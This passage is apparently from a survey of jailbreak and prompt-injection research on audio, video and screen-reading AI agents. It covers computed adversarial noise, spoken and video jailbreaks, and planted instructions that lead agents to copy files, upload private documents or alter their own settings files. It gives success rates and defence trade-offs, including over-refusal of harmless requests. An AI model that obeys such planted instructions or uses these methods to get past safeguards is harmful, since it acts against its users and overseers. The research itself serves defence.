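*SpeechGuard* (Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2024) attacked speech models with the gradient method that had used pictures to jailbreak MiniGPT-4. The Amazon team built four audio-language models from open language models and trained them to refuse harmful spoken questions. Fifteen people recorded 180 such questions. The attack computed noise that would make the model begin its answer by agreeing, the same kind of target that GCG uses for text.

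Among recordings that each model had originally handled safely, the attack worked for 93% to 97%. The noise was very faint, on average 62 to 68 decibels below the speech. The team measured this with a ratio of energies:

$$\text{SPR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\text{energy of the speech}}{\text{energy of the added noise}}$$

At 60 decibels, the speech has a million times as much energy as the noise. Random noise at that level worked for no more than 5% of recordings, even with three tries, so the attack depended on the computed pattern.

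The attack also depended on having the model's weights. Noise computed on one of the four models worked on another less than 20% of the time. On SpeechGPT, a public model from another group, it worked 6% to 10% of the time. Random noise worked better on SpeechGPT, at 20% to 22%, though it was given three tries. As with optimised images, near-perfect results on one model were of little use in predicting results on another.

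SpeechGPT's design makes gradient attacks harder. It divides sound into short frames and replaces each frame with the number of the closest entry in a fixed list:

$$I(x) = \underset{i}{\arg\min}\; \|x-c_i\|^2$$

Here $x$ is the encoder's vector for a frame, and the $c_i$ are the vectors in the list. A tiny change to the sound usually leaves the closest entry unchanged, so an attacker can't use the gradient to work out which way to adjust the recording.

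*AdvWave* (Kang, Xu and Li, 2024) attacks audio models in two stages. It first searches for a sequence of audio tokens that would produce the harmful answer, then computes a recording that the encoder would convert into that sequence. It also shapes the added noise to resemble everyday sounds, such as car horns or barking dogs.

Choosing a target answer was also difficult because some models repeat the question before answering and others start immediately. Kang and colleagues turned each harmful request into a harmless one, recorded how the model answered it, and adapted that format for the attack. They reported an average success rate 40% higher than that of existing text attacks read aloud by speech software. This is a fairly weak baseline because some of those attacks rely on exact strings of nonsense.

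*AdvWave* also reports near-perfect success on GPT-4o's speech interface within 30 queries per request. In this attack, a language model repeatedly rewrote the request using role play and persuasion, and speech software read each version aloud, with no computed noise added. The attack is therefore closer to the spoken stories of Shen and colleagues, and its success doesn't show that altered sound can jailbreak GPT-4o. Kang and colleagues called AdvWave the first jailbreak framework for audio-language models, although *SpeechGuard* had appeared seven months earlier.

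### Defences and their costs

Random noise can protect a model from noise computed to attack it. Peri and colleagues added random noise to every incoming recording, expecting it to mask the attack's precise pattern while leaving the encoder able to process the recording. The attack's success rate fell from at least 90% to about 8% or less, but the models also gave helpful answers to 7 to 12 fewer of 100 harmless questions. An attacker who took the defence into account raised the success rate back to 68% on the one model tested, though the attack noise then had to be far louder, only 10 decibels below the speech.

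In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026) compared two other defences on ten open models. One was VoiceShield, a separate classifier that screens incoming speech, and the other was a system message intended to make the model more cautious. The researchers converted 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests into synthetic speech and averaged the results across all ten models.

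| Defence | Average success of the plain harmful request and five attacks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 17.1% |
| VoiceShield | 16.5% | 30.7% |
| Cautious system message | 6.4% | 46.1% |

VoiceShield worked better against openly harmful wording than against changes in how the request sounded. The system message made every attack less successful, but the models then refused nearly half of the harmless requests. They would probably refuse a smaller share of everyday requests, because the harmless requests in this test set cover subjects similar to those of the harmful ones.

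| Attack | Tries | No defence | Cautious system message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1 | 7.1% | 0.3% |
| Spoken text jailbreak | 1 | 17.6% | 7.3% |
| Role play | 1 | 37.6% | 9.7% |
| Request among harmless tasks | 1 | 16.5% | 9.3% |
| Edited recordings | 20 | 22.3% | 2.2% |
| Different voices and languages | 20 | 45.8% | 9.8% |

Changing the voice and language was the most successful attack, but its effect can't be credited to voice alone. Feng and colleagues varied accent, emotion, age, gender and speed, but they also translated most of the requests, and only 283 of the 2,000 recordings were in English. The attack took about 75 seconds per request, including preparation and judging, compared with 12 seconds for role play, so a spoken story was the better choice for an attacker with limited time.

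The defences caused little delay. VoiceShield took 0.136 seconds to screen a request. For requests that all ten models refused, it reduced the average response time from 2.8 to 2.0 seconds, because blocked requests never reached the language model. For requests that all ten answered, the average rose from 6.3 to 6.6 seconds.

The system message appears to have made answers faster, at an average of 4.5 seconds, but that average covers only two requests. With no defence, all ten models answered 23 requests, so the two averages come from different sets of requests. Shorter answers may also be less useful.

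Qian and Li ran a small pilot trial of defences against emotional speech attacks on Qwen2-Audio. Adding random noise cut the attack success rate from 46.3% to 14.7%, but the model also refused 8.4% of harmless emotional recordings. Their own system, which checks the text, the voice and the model's response, cut the success rate to 3.2%, with 2.0% false refusals and a delay of 0.28 seconds. It needs access to the model's internal token scores, so an outside company could not add it to most commercial models. Attackers who adapted to the defence raised the success rate to the low teens.

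### Playing the attacks in a room

A user who wants to jailbreak a model can often send it the exact recording that worked in the laboratory, because many developers' interfaces accept audio files. The attack has to work through a microphone when a product takes audio no other way, or when a third party plays sounds near someone else's device, as in the attacks on agents.

Spoken jailbreaks should be the attacks most likely to work when played through a speaker, since the microphone only has to pick up the words. Shen and colleagues' requests, which were framed as fiction, worked when played from a laptop to a phone, though the phone was almost certainly using a pipeline system.

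A person can also speak in a panicked or commanding voice without special equipment. Qian and Li had three people record 20 requests each. The panicked recordings succeeded 25 times out of 60 (41.7%) and the commanding ones 19 times (31.7%), close to the rates for synthetic speech on Qwen2-Audio. But the 60 recordings reused the same few speakers and requests, and the paper gives no rate for the same people speaking calmly, so the results don't show how much their delivery helped.

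In the same study, Qian and Li played recordings from a smartphone one metre away in a quiet room. Some recordings still produced harmful answers, but less often than when they sent the files directly. They did not have complete counts of the trials and gave no success rate, so the size of the drop is unknown.

Edited recordings that succeed become less reliable after small changes. When Hughes and colleagues recreated working clips with the same edits, the new files sounded identical but differed slightly in their data, and the success rate on Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 14.6% to 9.7%. Speeding up a recording by 10% before applying the edits made it about a tenth as reliable. Playing a clip aloud in a room would also change its sound, though this matters less to an attacker who keeps trying new edits. Time is a bigger obstacle, since playing 7,200 six-second clips would take 12 hours for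 a single request, not counting the model's replies.

OpenAI had seen background noise and echoes weaken GPT-4o's safety, so attacks might be more likely to succeed in an ordinary room. In tests by Hughes and colleagues, echoes had very little effect on Gemini and on DiVA, an open model, and background noise alone made attacks only slightly more successful. Those tests used simulated conditions and don't rule out a larger effect on GPT-4o.

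The faint attack noise in *SpeechGuard* would be unlikely to work if played in a room. A quiet room's background noise is roughly 30 decibels below a speaking voice, while the attack noise was more than 60 decibels below the voice. The study's defence stopped most attacks by adding random noise much quieter than a room's. An attacker could compute louder noise that tolerates such interference, and Feng and colleagues cite research that does this by simulating distortions during the calculation. But people nearby would be more likely to hear the louder noise.

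Attackers can use ultrasound to keep speech inaudible to people, as *DolphinAttack* showed with the voice assistants of 2017. Those assistants had no trained refusals, so the experiment showed that hidden speech can reach a device, but not that it can jailbreak a model.

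## Attacks through video

Researchers started testing jailbreaks with video later than with still images, and have much less evidence about video. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues analysed in detail, only four specifically targeted video. The published studies consistently show that videos can jailbreak the models that accept them. It is less clear whether a video works better than a still image, because much of video's success comes from weaknesses that image attacks also exploit.

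### How a model receives a video

Most models treat a video as a series of still images. Software selects some of the frames, and the model converts them into visual tokens, which it processes in order along with the user's words. Some models also record the time of each frame. Many don't process the soundtrack, while others use an audio encoder to add it to the same sequence.

*Video-SafetyBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave each model 16 evenly spaced frames from a ten-second video. At 24 frames per second, such a video has 240 frames, so the model would receive only one in 15.

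The order of frames in a video can convey meaning that no single frame does. For example, a still image of a hand on a wallet in someone else's bag doesn't show whether the hand is taking the wallet or returning it. A video can also show a sentence a few words at a time, so that viewers must watch the whole video to read it.

In *SceneJail*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the second case on eight models. They wrote harmful requests on objects in generated scenes, such as notebooks, and showed each request either in full or in five consecutive parts. On the 750 requests from HADES, the full version succeeded 91.5% of the time and the split version 89.4%. The models could evidently join the parts, but splitting a request did not make them more likely to comply. Splitting mainly matters for safety checks that look at single frames, which can miss a request that no frame shows in full.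 Both rates are high partly because the attack adapted to the model's answers and had up to 25 tries per request.

### Altered pixels and VideoJail

Some early attacks on video models altered pixels, as earlier research had done with photographs. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists two such attacks and classifies both as adversarial attacks, a category it separates from jailbreaks. FMM-Attack, from 2024, needed white-box access to its target, Video-ChatGPT. I2V-MLLM was a black-box attack that relied on transfer.

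In *VideoJail*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to get harmful answers by turning harmful images into videos with a video generator. They added typed instructions that pointed the model to a request inside the video. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, which could detect harmful pictures, they used a jigsaw-puzzle version of the attack. Success rates were much lower when other groups repeated the attack on mostly newer models.

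| Study | Version and requests | Models | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | VideoJail | LLaVA-Video | 96.5% |
| Hu and colleagues | VideoJail | Qwen2-VL | 96.0% |
| Hu and colleagues | Jigsaw version | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 92.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | VideoJail, HADES | Eight models | 53.3% on average |
| Chen and colleagues | VideoJail, FigStep's questions | Eight models | 38.9% on average |
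| Wang and colleagues | VideoJail-Pro | Five models | 0.3% to 23.1% |

The last row comes from *Breaking Multimodal LLM Safety via Video-Driven Prompting* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), which attributes the poor results to some models' inability to solve the puzzle. The 2.1% it reports for Qwen2-VL therefore doesn't contradict the original 96.0%, which came from the version without a puzzle.

The choice of judge may explain part of the drop. Both later studies used Llama Guard 3, which missed 28.6% of harmful answers when Liu and colleagues compared its judgments with people's. But at that miss rate, a true rate of 96% would still have appeared as about 69%, well above what Chen and colleagues found. The high rates probably depended on the particular models and requests.

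### Harmless-looking questions about harmful videos

Video-SafetyBench is the broadest test of video jailbreaks, evaluating 24 models on 1,132 generated videos. It pairs each video with two questions, for a total of 2,264 video-question pairs. One question is openly harmful, and the other replaces the harmful words with a reference to the video. For example, the name of a weapon might become "the device shown in the video".

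An open language model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged the answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Instead of taking the single most likely mark, Liu and colleagues used the average weighted by the judge's own probabilities:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k \, p(k)$$

Here $p(k)$ is the probability that the judge gives mark $k$. If it gives a 2 with probability 0.5, a 4 with probability 0.3 and a 5 with probability 0.2, the score is 3.2, even though the most likely mark is 2. An attack counted as successful if the score exceeded 2.85, a threshold chosen to match human judgments. With this rule, the judge's verdicts matched the majority vote of at least three people on 91% of 1,132 answers.

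| Model | Openly harmful question | Harmless-looking question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.9% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 22.4% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 41.3% | 74.0% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 77.7% | 84.5% |
| Average of all 24 | 39.1% | 67.2% |

Not all of these answers are equally worrying. On the openly harmful questions, about 56 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 89 failures concerned specialised advice, which Liu and colleagues describe as low-risk. Such advice made up only about a quarter of its failures on the harmless-looking questions.

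The harmless-looking questions work much like the image synonyms that OpenAI tested in 2023, so their success doesn't show that the attack needs moving images.

Liu and colleagues also compared their benchmark with four sets of image attacks, and found higher success rates with video on all three models they tested. But the comparison used only the harmless-looking questions. On those, video attacks on Qwen2.5-VL-72B succeeded 74.0% of the time, compared with 66.9% for MM-SafetyBench and 40.8% for FigStep. On the openly harmful questions, the video success rate was 41.3%, about the same as for FigStep and well below MM-SafetyBench. The sets also contain different requests, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of video.

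### Recognising harm without refusing

*V-DEAL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models answer harmless-looking questions because they haven't understood the video. It used six open models and 5,020 videos from three benchmarks, including Video-SafetyBench. When asked to describe the videos, the models labelled the main features correctly between 81% and 96% of the time. Yet they refused only 14.2% of harmless-looking questions, compared with 53.1% of openly harmful questions about the same videos. A language model judged the attacks successful 48.3% of the time with harmless-looking questions and 35.8% of the time with openly harmful ones.

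The study also tested typed questions without a video. For five of the six models, a harmful video with a harmless-looking question succeeded more often than any other input, including a harmful question typed by itself.

To see why, Zhang and colleagues looked for a pattern inside each model that goes with refusing. They averaged its internal vectors for inputs labelled as refusals and for other inputs, then took the direction from one average to the other:

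$$w = \frac{\mu_{\text{refusal}} - \mu_{\text{other}}}{\|\mu_{\text{refusal}} - \mu_{\text{other}}\|_2}$$

An input's score measures how far its vector lies along $w$, and a higher score means the input more closely resembles those associated with refusals. On MiniCPM-o 4.5, harmless-looking text scored −8.1 on average. Adding a harmful video moved the model towards refusing, raising the score to 10.8, but a harmful text question without video scored 42.0. On two Qwen models, adding the video slightly lowered the score.

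Zhang and colleagues then used a system message to make the models consider harmful content in the video before answering. This cut the average attack success rate from 48.3% to 0.8%. The defense is useful only if the models still answer questions about harmless videos.

### A new weakness or a repeated image

Much of the success of these attacks comes from the pictures themselves. When Liu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-72B only one frame of each video, harmless-looking questions succeeded 66.9% of the time, compared with 77.2% with 64 frames. On average, videos succeeded 8.6 percentage points more often than still images. Some of that increase may come from showing the model more of the scene, since a single frame can leave out the object the question refers to.

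Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by turning FigStep's images into five-second videos in which nothing moved, so the extra frames contained nothing new. The average success rate rose from 35.7% to 43.8% on one set of requests and from 30.4% to 35.5% on the other. It rose in 14 of 16 comparisons, and both exceptions involved closed models.

Wang and colleagues found a smaller and less consistent effect with four identical frames. FigStep's average success rate across five models rose from 25.9% to 28.6%, but repetition raised the average for only three of the six kinds of image they tried and lowered it for the other three. Their claim that simply repeating a harmful image strengthens an attack is therefore too broad.

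Kang, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed comparison in *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video*. They made four two-second clips for each of 1,460 harmful requests and tested eight open models, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Only answers that received the highest score on a five-point harm scale counted as successes. The table shows the results for four of the models when the request was written in the picture.

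| Input | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B | LLaVA-Video-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four different clips, as separate images | 50.5% | 58.0% | 46.7% | 32.8% |
| Four different clips, as a video | 80.3% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 50.7% |
| Written request alone, as a video | 67.5% | 72.7% | 64.9% | 39.5% |
| One clip, played once | 69.0% | 72.4% | 64.0% | 49.9% |
| One clip, played four times | 63.8% | 54.7% | 45.3% | 28.4% |

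The first two rows are the best evidence that video itself is a weakness. Both use frames from the same clips, but sending the frames as a video raised the success rate by 15 to 30 percentage points. The models may not have received identical images in both cases, since many models shrink video frames to save tokens.

Movement had a less consistent effect. On Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, a video showing only the written request worked almost as well as four different scenes, but the scenes helped on the other two models.

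Kang and colleagues found that four different clips worked better than one clip played four times, and concluded that variety makes video attacks stronger. But variety clearly helped on only one of the four models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On the other three, four different clips worked hardly any better than a single clip played once. They beat the repeated clip because repetition made the attack much less successful, for reasons that are unclear.

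The number of frames also seems to matter little once a model has seen the content. Kang and colleagues raised the rate from four to eight frames per second on four Qwen models and found no significant difference. On closed models, using five clips instead of one raised the success rate of written requests on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 34.3% to 41.3%, but lowered it on GPT-5 mini from 26.2% to 23.3%.

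None of these experiments shuffled the frames, which would test directly whether their order matters. The closest evidence comes from *TempJail* (2026), an attack that puts the request in subtitles. Choosing when the subtitles appeared worked better than spacing them evenly, which suggests that timing can matter. The full attack succeeded about 70% of the time on GPT-5, compared with 20% for the best earlier video attack.

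The scene behind the words may matter less. *TempJail* remained highly effective on a plain white background, and adding a generated scene did not help on GPT-5. Chen and colleagues reported that even randomly chosen scenes raised success by about 30 points over a white background. However, their white-background results on three models are identical to those for the repeated FigStep image. This suggests that the white background was tried only once per request, while scenes were tried up to 25 times, which could explain much of the gain.

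### Video with sound

In *Omni-SafetyBench*, Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested models that accept pictures, video and sound together. They converted each of 972 harmful requests into 24 formats, making 23,328 test cases, and ran these on seven open models and four versions of Gemini. Five language models judged the answers by majority vote.

The success rate counts only cases in which the model understood the input. For example, if a model understands 60 of 100 inputs and gives harmful answers to 15 of those, its rate is 25%, not 15%. This keeps a model from looking safe just because it can't understand a video.

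| Model | One kind of input | Text with one other kind | Text, speech and a picture or video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8% | 19.8% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.9% | 25.6% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 11.2% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 17.6% | 47.3% | 60.2% |

Combining inputs made most models less safe, but these averages don't isolate the effect of adding sound to video because the last column includes both still images with speech and videos with speech. The speech also repeated the harmful content already in the picture, so the test doesn't cover cases where a soundtrack changes the meaning of a scene.

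Two studies leave most of this gap open. *The Alignment Curse* (2026) tested only text and sound attacks on models that also accept video. *Omni-UBench* (2026) covers text, images, sound and video, but tests moderation models rather than the models that answer users.

### Live cameras

OpenAI added live camera input to ChatGPT's voice mode in December 2024, and Google began bringing it to Gemini Live in spring 2025. OpenAI's outside testers had already tested real-time video in GPT-4o, but the company did not publish how often their jailbreak attempts succeeded.

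The studies described here all used prepared images or videos, so none of them gives a success rate for attacks through a live camera. A user can point a phone's live camera at an object and ask about "this", the same kind of question that worked best in Video-SafetyBench. The model also has to respond while the scene is changing, and tests with finished videos don't measure how that affects its refusals.

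## Attacks on agents that read screens or hear sound

Most attacks on agents are prompt injections, so the victim is an honest user, as in the ChatGPT demonstrations of October 2023. The attacker controls something the agent sees or hears while working for that user, such as a product photograph, an advertisement on a web page or a voice in the background. Most of the ChatGPT demonstrations produced only a bad answer, but an agent that follows a planted instruction can delete a file or send a message.

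Refusal training again gives limited protection, because the planted task may be ordinary work, such as uploading a bank document.

### Planted instructions in images and sounds, July 2023

*Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) appeared a few weeks after the first papers on jailbreak images and described attacks on honest users. In its scenario, an attacker emails a user an interesting picture or sound clip, or puts it on a website, and the user asks a chatbot about it. The chatbot doesn't need internet access, because the user gives it the picture or clip.

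Researchers with white-box access to two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT, used gradients to alter an image or, for PandaGPT, a sound recording until the model's first answer was text they had chosen. An attacker can't know what the user will ask, so the researchers computed the changes for a likely question, "Can you describe this image?"

In the simpler version, the model outputs a single message, such as a link to a fraudulent website. The other version, dialog poisoning, affects the rest of the conversation. The picture makes the model begin by promising to follow an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. A chatbot's earlier answers are part of the input for each new one, so the promise continues to influence it. LLaVA could still answer questions about the picture's content.

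These examples were reported without success rates, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it works. The team did not limit how much it changed the pictures and sounds, and a user could read the planted instruction in the model's first answer.

Plain words written on a picture or spoken in a recording did not work on either model. Three months later, visible words were enough to redirect GPT-4V, probably because it was better at reading text in images.

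### From a screenshot to an action

A computer-use agent works in a loop. It takes a screenshot, and its model writes the next step as text. A program called a parser turns that text into a click, a keystroke or a command, and the computer carries it out. The agent then takes another screenshot. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, describe one round of this loop with three functions, slightly simplified here:

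$$y_t = M(I_t, b, h_t), \qquad a_t = P(y_t), \qquad E_{t+1} = T(E_t, a_t)$$

The model $M$ receives the screenshot $I_t$, the user's task $b$ and the history $h_t$, and writes the text $y_t$. The parser $P$ converts $y_t$ into an action $a_t$, which changes the state of the computer from $E_t$ to $E_{t+1}$. The attacker controls only part of $I_t$.

One of their successful attacks began with a harmless job, installing a program called tmux:

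1. The agent opened a technical web page, and its screenshot included an image with altered pixels.
2. The model wrote a command that the user had not asked for.
3. The parser accepted the text as an instruction to open a terminal, the window for typed commands, and enter the command there.
4. The computer ran the command and copied a file into a folder chosen by the attacker.

The agent then went back to installing tmux. A user who checked only on the installation could easily have missed the theft.

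### One image and a million agents

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) studied how an attack could spread between agents without further help from the attacker. They simulated up to a million LLaVA-1.5 agents that chatted in random pairs. Each agent kept an album of recent pictures. In every round, one agent in each pair picked a picture from its album and asked its partner about it. The partner answered and saved a copy of the picture.

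The attacker optimised one image so that an agent's search function would choose it over other pictures, and so that the resulting question and answer would both be harmful. The attacker then placed it in the album of one agent out of a million. After 27 to 31 rounds, almost all of the agents were producing harmful output.

The spread follows the kind of equation that epidemiologists use for infections:

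$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{\beta c(1-c)}{2} - \gamma c$$

Here $c$ is the share of agents that carry the image, and $\beta$ is the chance that a carrier that asks a question passes the image to a partner that lacks it. $\gamma$ is the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round, which happens when newer pictures push it out of the album. The first term is divided by two because only the half of agents that ask questions can pass the image on.

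While carriers are rare, each one creates about $\beta/2$ new carriers per round. The image therefore dies out if $\beta \le 2\gamma$. Otherwise, the share of carriers settles at $1-2\gamma/\beta$. For example, with a $\beta$ of 0.8 and a $\gamma$ of 0.1, three quarters of the agents would carry the image. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.4 would eventually eliminate the image.

Larger populations offer little protection, because the time the image takes to spread grows only with the logarithm of population size. If carriers always passed the image on and never lost it, the formula implies that reaching a billion agents would take only about 14 more rounds than reaching a million. Any defence that kept $\beta$ at or below $2\gamma$ would stop the spread, but Gu and colleagues had no practical way to do this.

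Every agent in the simulation ran the same model, which helped the attacker. Optimised images rarely work on other models, so such an image would probably spread less well among agents from different developers.

### Product pictures, pop-ups and advertisements

In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) cast the attacker as a seller who can change only their own listing. They wrote 200 attack tasks for VisualWebArena, a test environment with a shop, a classified-advertisement site and a forum. The seller might want an agent to put a product in the user's basket or report the wrong price.

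In the image attack, the seller altered one product picture, which took up less than 5% of the page, by at most 16 of 256 brightness levels. The most successful attack achieved the seller's goal 67% of the time, even though some of the agents used closed models such as GPT-4o. Some agents use a separate model to caption pictures before the main model reads the page. An attacker who has the captioning model's weights can compute a picture that produces a false caption.

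Wu and colleagues traced how such an error passes from one part of an agent to the next. In their example, 80% of captions point the main model towards the attacker's goal and the model follows half of them, so at most 40% of its actions can serve the attacker. Adding a component that checks the agent's work can lower the attack's success rate, but it can also raise it if the attacker's picture fools the checker too. A checker that the attacker left alone cut the success rate by 23% in relative terms, while attacking the checkers in two more elaborate agents raised it by 15% and 20% compared with simpler agents.

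The 67% figure applies only once an agent has encountered the attack. The team chose tasks that an agent could already complete and started each test on the page that contained the attacker's content.

In November 2024, Zhang, Yu and Yang showed in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* that attackers can mislead agents with visible pop-ups. The researchers added pop-ups that people would normally recognise and ignore to VisualWebArena and OSWorld, a test environment for desktop tasks. Agents clicked them 86% of the time on average, and their success at the user's tasks fell by 47%. Telling the agents to ignore pop-ups didn't help, nor did labelling the pop-ups as advertisements.

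The pop-up study counted a click as a success, whatever happened next. In *MIRAGE*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026) later tested pop-ups on the web agent SeeAct with four open models, but counted an attack as successful only if the agent selected the exact action and button the attacker wanted. By that measure, pop-ups succeeded 3.7% to 9.8% of the time. The models and tasks also differed, so the stricter measure may not explain all of the difference in success rates.

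MIRAGE's own attack places an optimised image in a small part of a trusted page, such as an advertising slot. It succeeded 70.2% to 97.2% of the time on the same four models. The attack required white-box access, which Dai and colleagues acknowledge limits its use against closed models. They tested it on saved screenshots from 163 tasks, so they measured which action the agent chose but not the effect that action would have had on a live website.

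### VPI-Bench

Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *VPI-Bench*, tested whether agents would fully carry out planted instructions, such as deleting files or uploading private documents. They built 306 test cases using imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. The instructions appeared in pop-ups on the first three sites and in messages or emails on the other two. A person would usually have noticed them, but the researchers assumed that the user had left the agent to work alone.

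Two of the eight agents were Claude models with full control of a computer, and the other six could use only a browser. Three language models read the record of each run and decided by majority vote whether the agent had attempted the planted task and whether it had completed it. Their verdicts matched human labels 98% of the time for attempts and 95% for completion. The table gives the share of completed tasks for four of the agents.

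| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5, browser | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |

The study's headline success rates, up to 51% for computer-use agents and 100% for browser agents, both come from small groups of cases. The published percentages are consistent with 13 Messenger cases for the computer-use agents and 19 Amazon cases for the browser agents, each run three times. The 51% would then be 20 successes in 39 runs. The same inferred counts give success rates across all five platforms of about 13% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 30% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when they controlled a computer.

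Cao and colleagues suggest that the computer-use agents did better because Anthropic had added protections to its framework. That may be part of the reason, but the two kinds of agent had different test cases, and browser agents could also find the planted words in a page's code. On Messenger, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was safer as a browser agent than as a computer-use agent.

The user's own task had a large effect on how often the agent attempted the planted one. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent attempted the planted task in 96.7% of email cases when the user had asked it to reply to messages, but in only 16.7% when the user had asked for a summary. This is probably because an instruction to send something fits better into a task that already involves writing emails. Adding a warning to the system message had no consistent effect.

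### Three success rates for the same attack

In VPI-Bench, agents that attempted a planted task usually completed it. Far more attacks failed partway in *AgentHijack*, which measured success at three points in the agent's loop.

Liu and colleagues combined 15 malicious goals with two websites and four harmless user tasks, making 120 cases for each of five open models. The goals included copying a private key, changing a settings file and stopping a service. They computed the altered images for each model using that model's own weights. All the tests ran on isolated machines.

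The three rates count the following, each out of 600 cases:

- **Text (T-ASR):** the model's output contained the attacker's full target text. This happened in 507 cases, or 84.5%.
- **Action (TAPR):** the parser recognised the output as the attacker's intended action. This happened in 282 cases, or 47.0%.
- **End to end (E2E-ASR):** a check of the computer confirmed the intended change, such as a copied file. This happened in 122 cases, or 20.3%.

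The final rate is the product of the shares that survived each stage:

$$\frac{507}{600} \times \frac{282}{507} \times \frac{122}{282} \approx 0.845 \times 0.556 \times 0.433 \approx 0.203$$

The choice of measure also changes which model looks safest. The next table gives the number of cases out of 120.

| Model | Target text | Accepted action | Change to the computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 107 | 80 | 67 |
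| Aguvis-7B | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85 | 52 | 17 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 95 | 60 | 8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 120 | 30 | 0 |

UI-TARS wrote the target text every time, so it looks the most vulnerable by the first measure, but it was the only model that the attack never harmed by the last measure. Qwen3.5-4B accounted for more than half of all completed attacks. Without it, the end-to-end rate would be 11.5%.

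Many of the attacks failed because of the models' mistakes rather than their caution. Aguvis often wrote explanations or malformed commands, EvoCUA kept inspecting the page, and UI-TARS clicked in the wrong places. More capable versions of these models might make fewer such mistakes and so complete more attacks. The Qwen models sometimes went back to the user's task, which is what a safe agent should do, though the study doesn't show that they had recognised the attack.

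The parser accounts for only part of the drop from 84.5% to 47.0%. Liu and colleagues report measuring the text rate offline, before the image went onto a live web page. Browsers can crop, compress or slightly move an image, and some images that had worked offline no longer produced the command.

The attack was also very sensitive to position. In a separate test, an image produced the target text in 11 of 12 tries at the position it was computed for, but in none of 96 tries at eight other positions. An attacker would have to know in advance how the page would appear on the victim's screen. However, all four harmless tasks already required the agent to open a terminal, which may have made the attacks easier than during ordinary browsing.

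### Recent closed models

In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) found that older visual injections worked poorly on closed models from 2026. They gave each model 100 pictures of documents, each with an ordinary question. The attack had to make the model call a particular tool with exactly the right details, for example to pay a chosen account. It failed if the model only described the call or made a spelling mistake in it.

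| Model | Optimised images, three methods | Written instruction, as in VPI-Bench | New attack, fixed wording | New attack, adapted wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 9% | 6% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% to 10% | 18% | 32% | 85% |

One of the three optimised-image methods came from Wu and colleagues' study. The images had to be computed on other models, so their failure is consistent with earlier results on transfer. Models can read written instructions, but Chen and colleagues suggest that the models may treat the words as part of the document instead of as instructions to follow.

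The paper's own attack also puts words in the picture, but a language model rewrites them after seeing how the target responds, with up to 1,600 tries for each task. On Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the attack worked mostly because of this repeated rewriting, since a fixed version was about as ineffective as the older written instructions. As with jailbreaks, the models looked much safer when tested with fixed attacks than with an adaptive one.

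The adaptive attack was even better at extracting private details that the system message had told the model to protect. It succeeded for 90% of requests on Claude Opus 4.7 and 99% on the other two models, compared with at most 1% for the older methods.

An attacker who can't test images on the victim's model is at a disadvantage but may still succeed. Images developed against Claude Opus 4.7 produced the attacker's chosen tool call in 20% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Earlier attacks that used optimised images transferred far less well.

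These results don't show how much models have improved since VPI-Bench, because that study used interactive websites and different goals. Chen and colleagues placed the picture in the user's own message. They expected the attack to be less effective if a tool supplied the picture, but did not test this.

The researchers also tested a more realistic setting, a simulated version of the open-source assistant OpenClaw connected to a Discord channel. The attacker, another member of the channel, tried to make the assistant change its own settings files. Text alone worked in 0% of cases with GPT-5.5 and 32% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, while text combined with a picture worked in 90% and 100%, respectively. The researchers then used one such picture and message on their own real OpenClaw agent, which downloaded and ran a harmful script.

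### Detecting planted instructions

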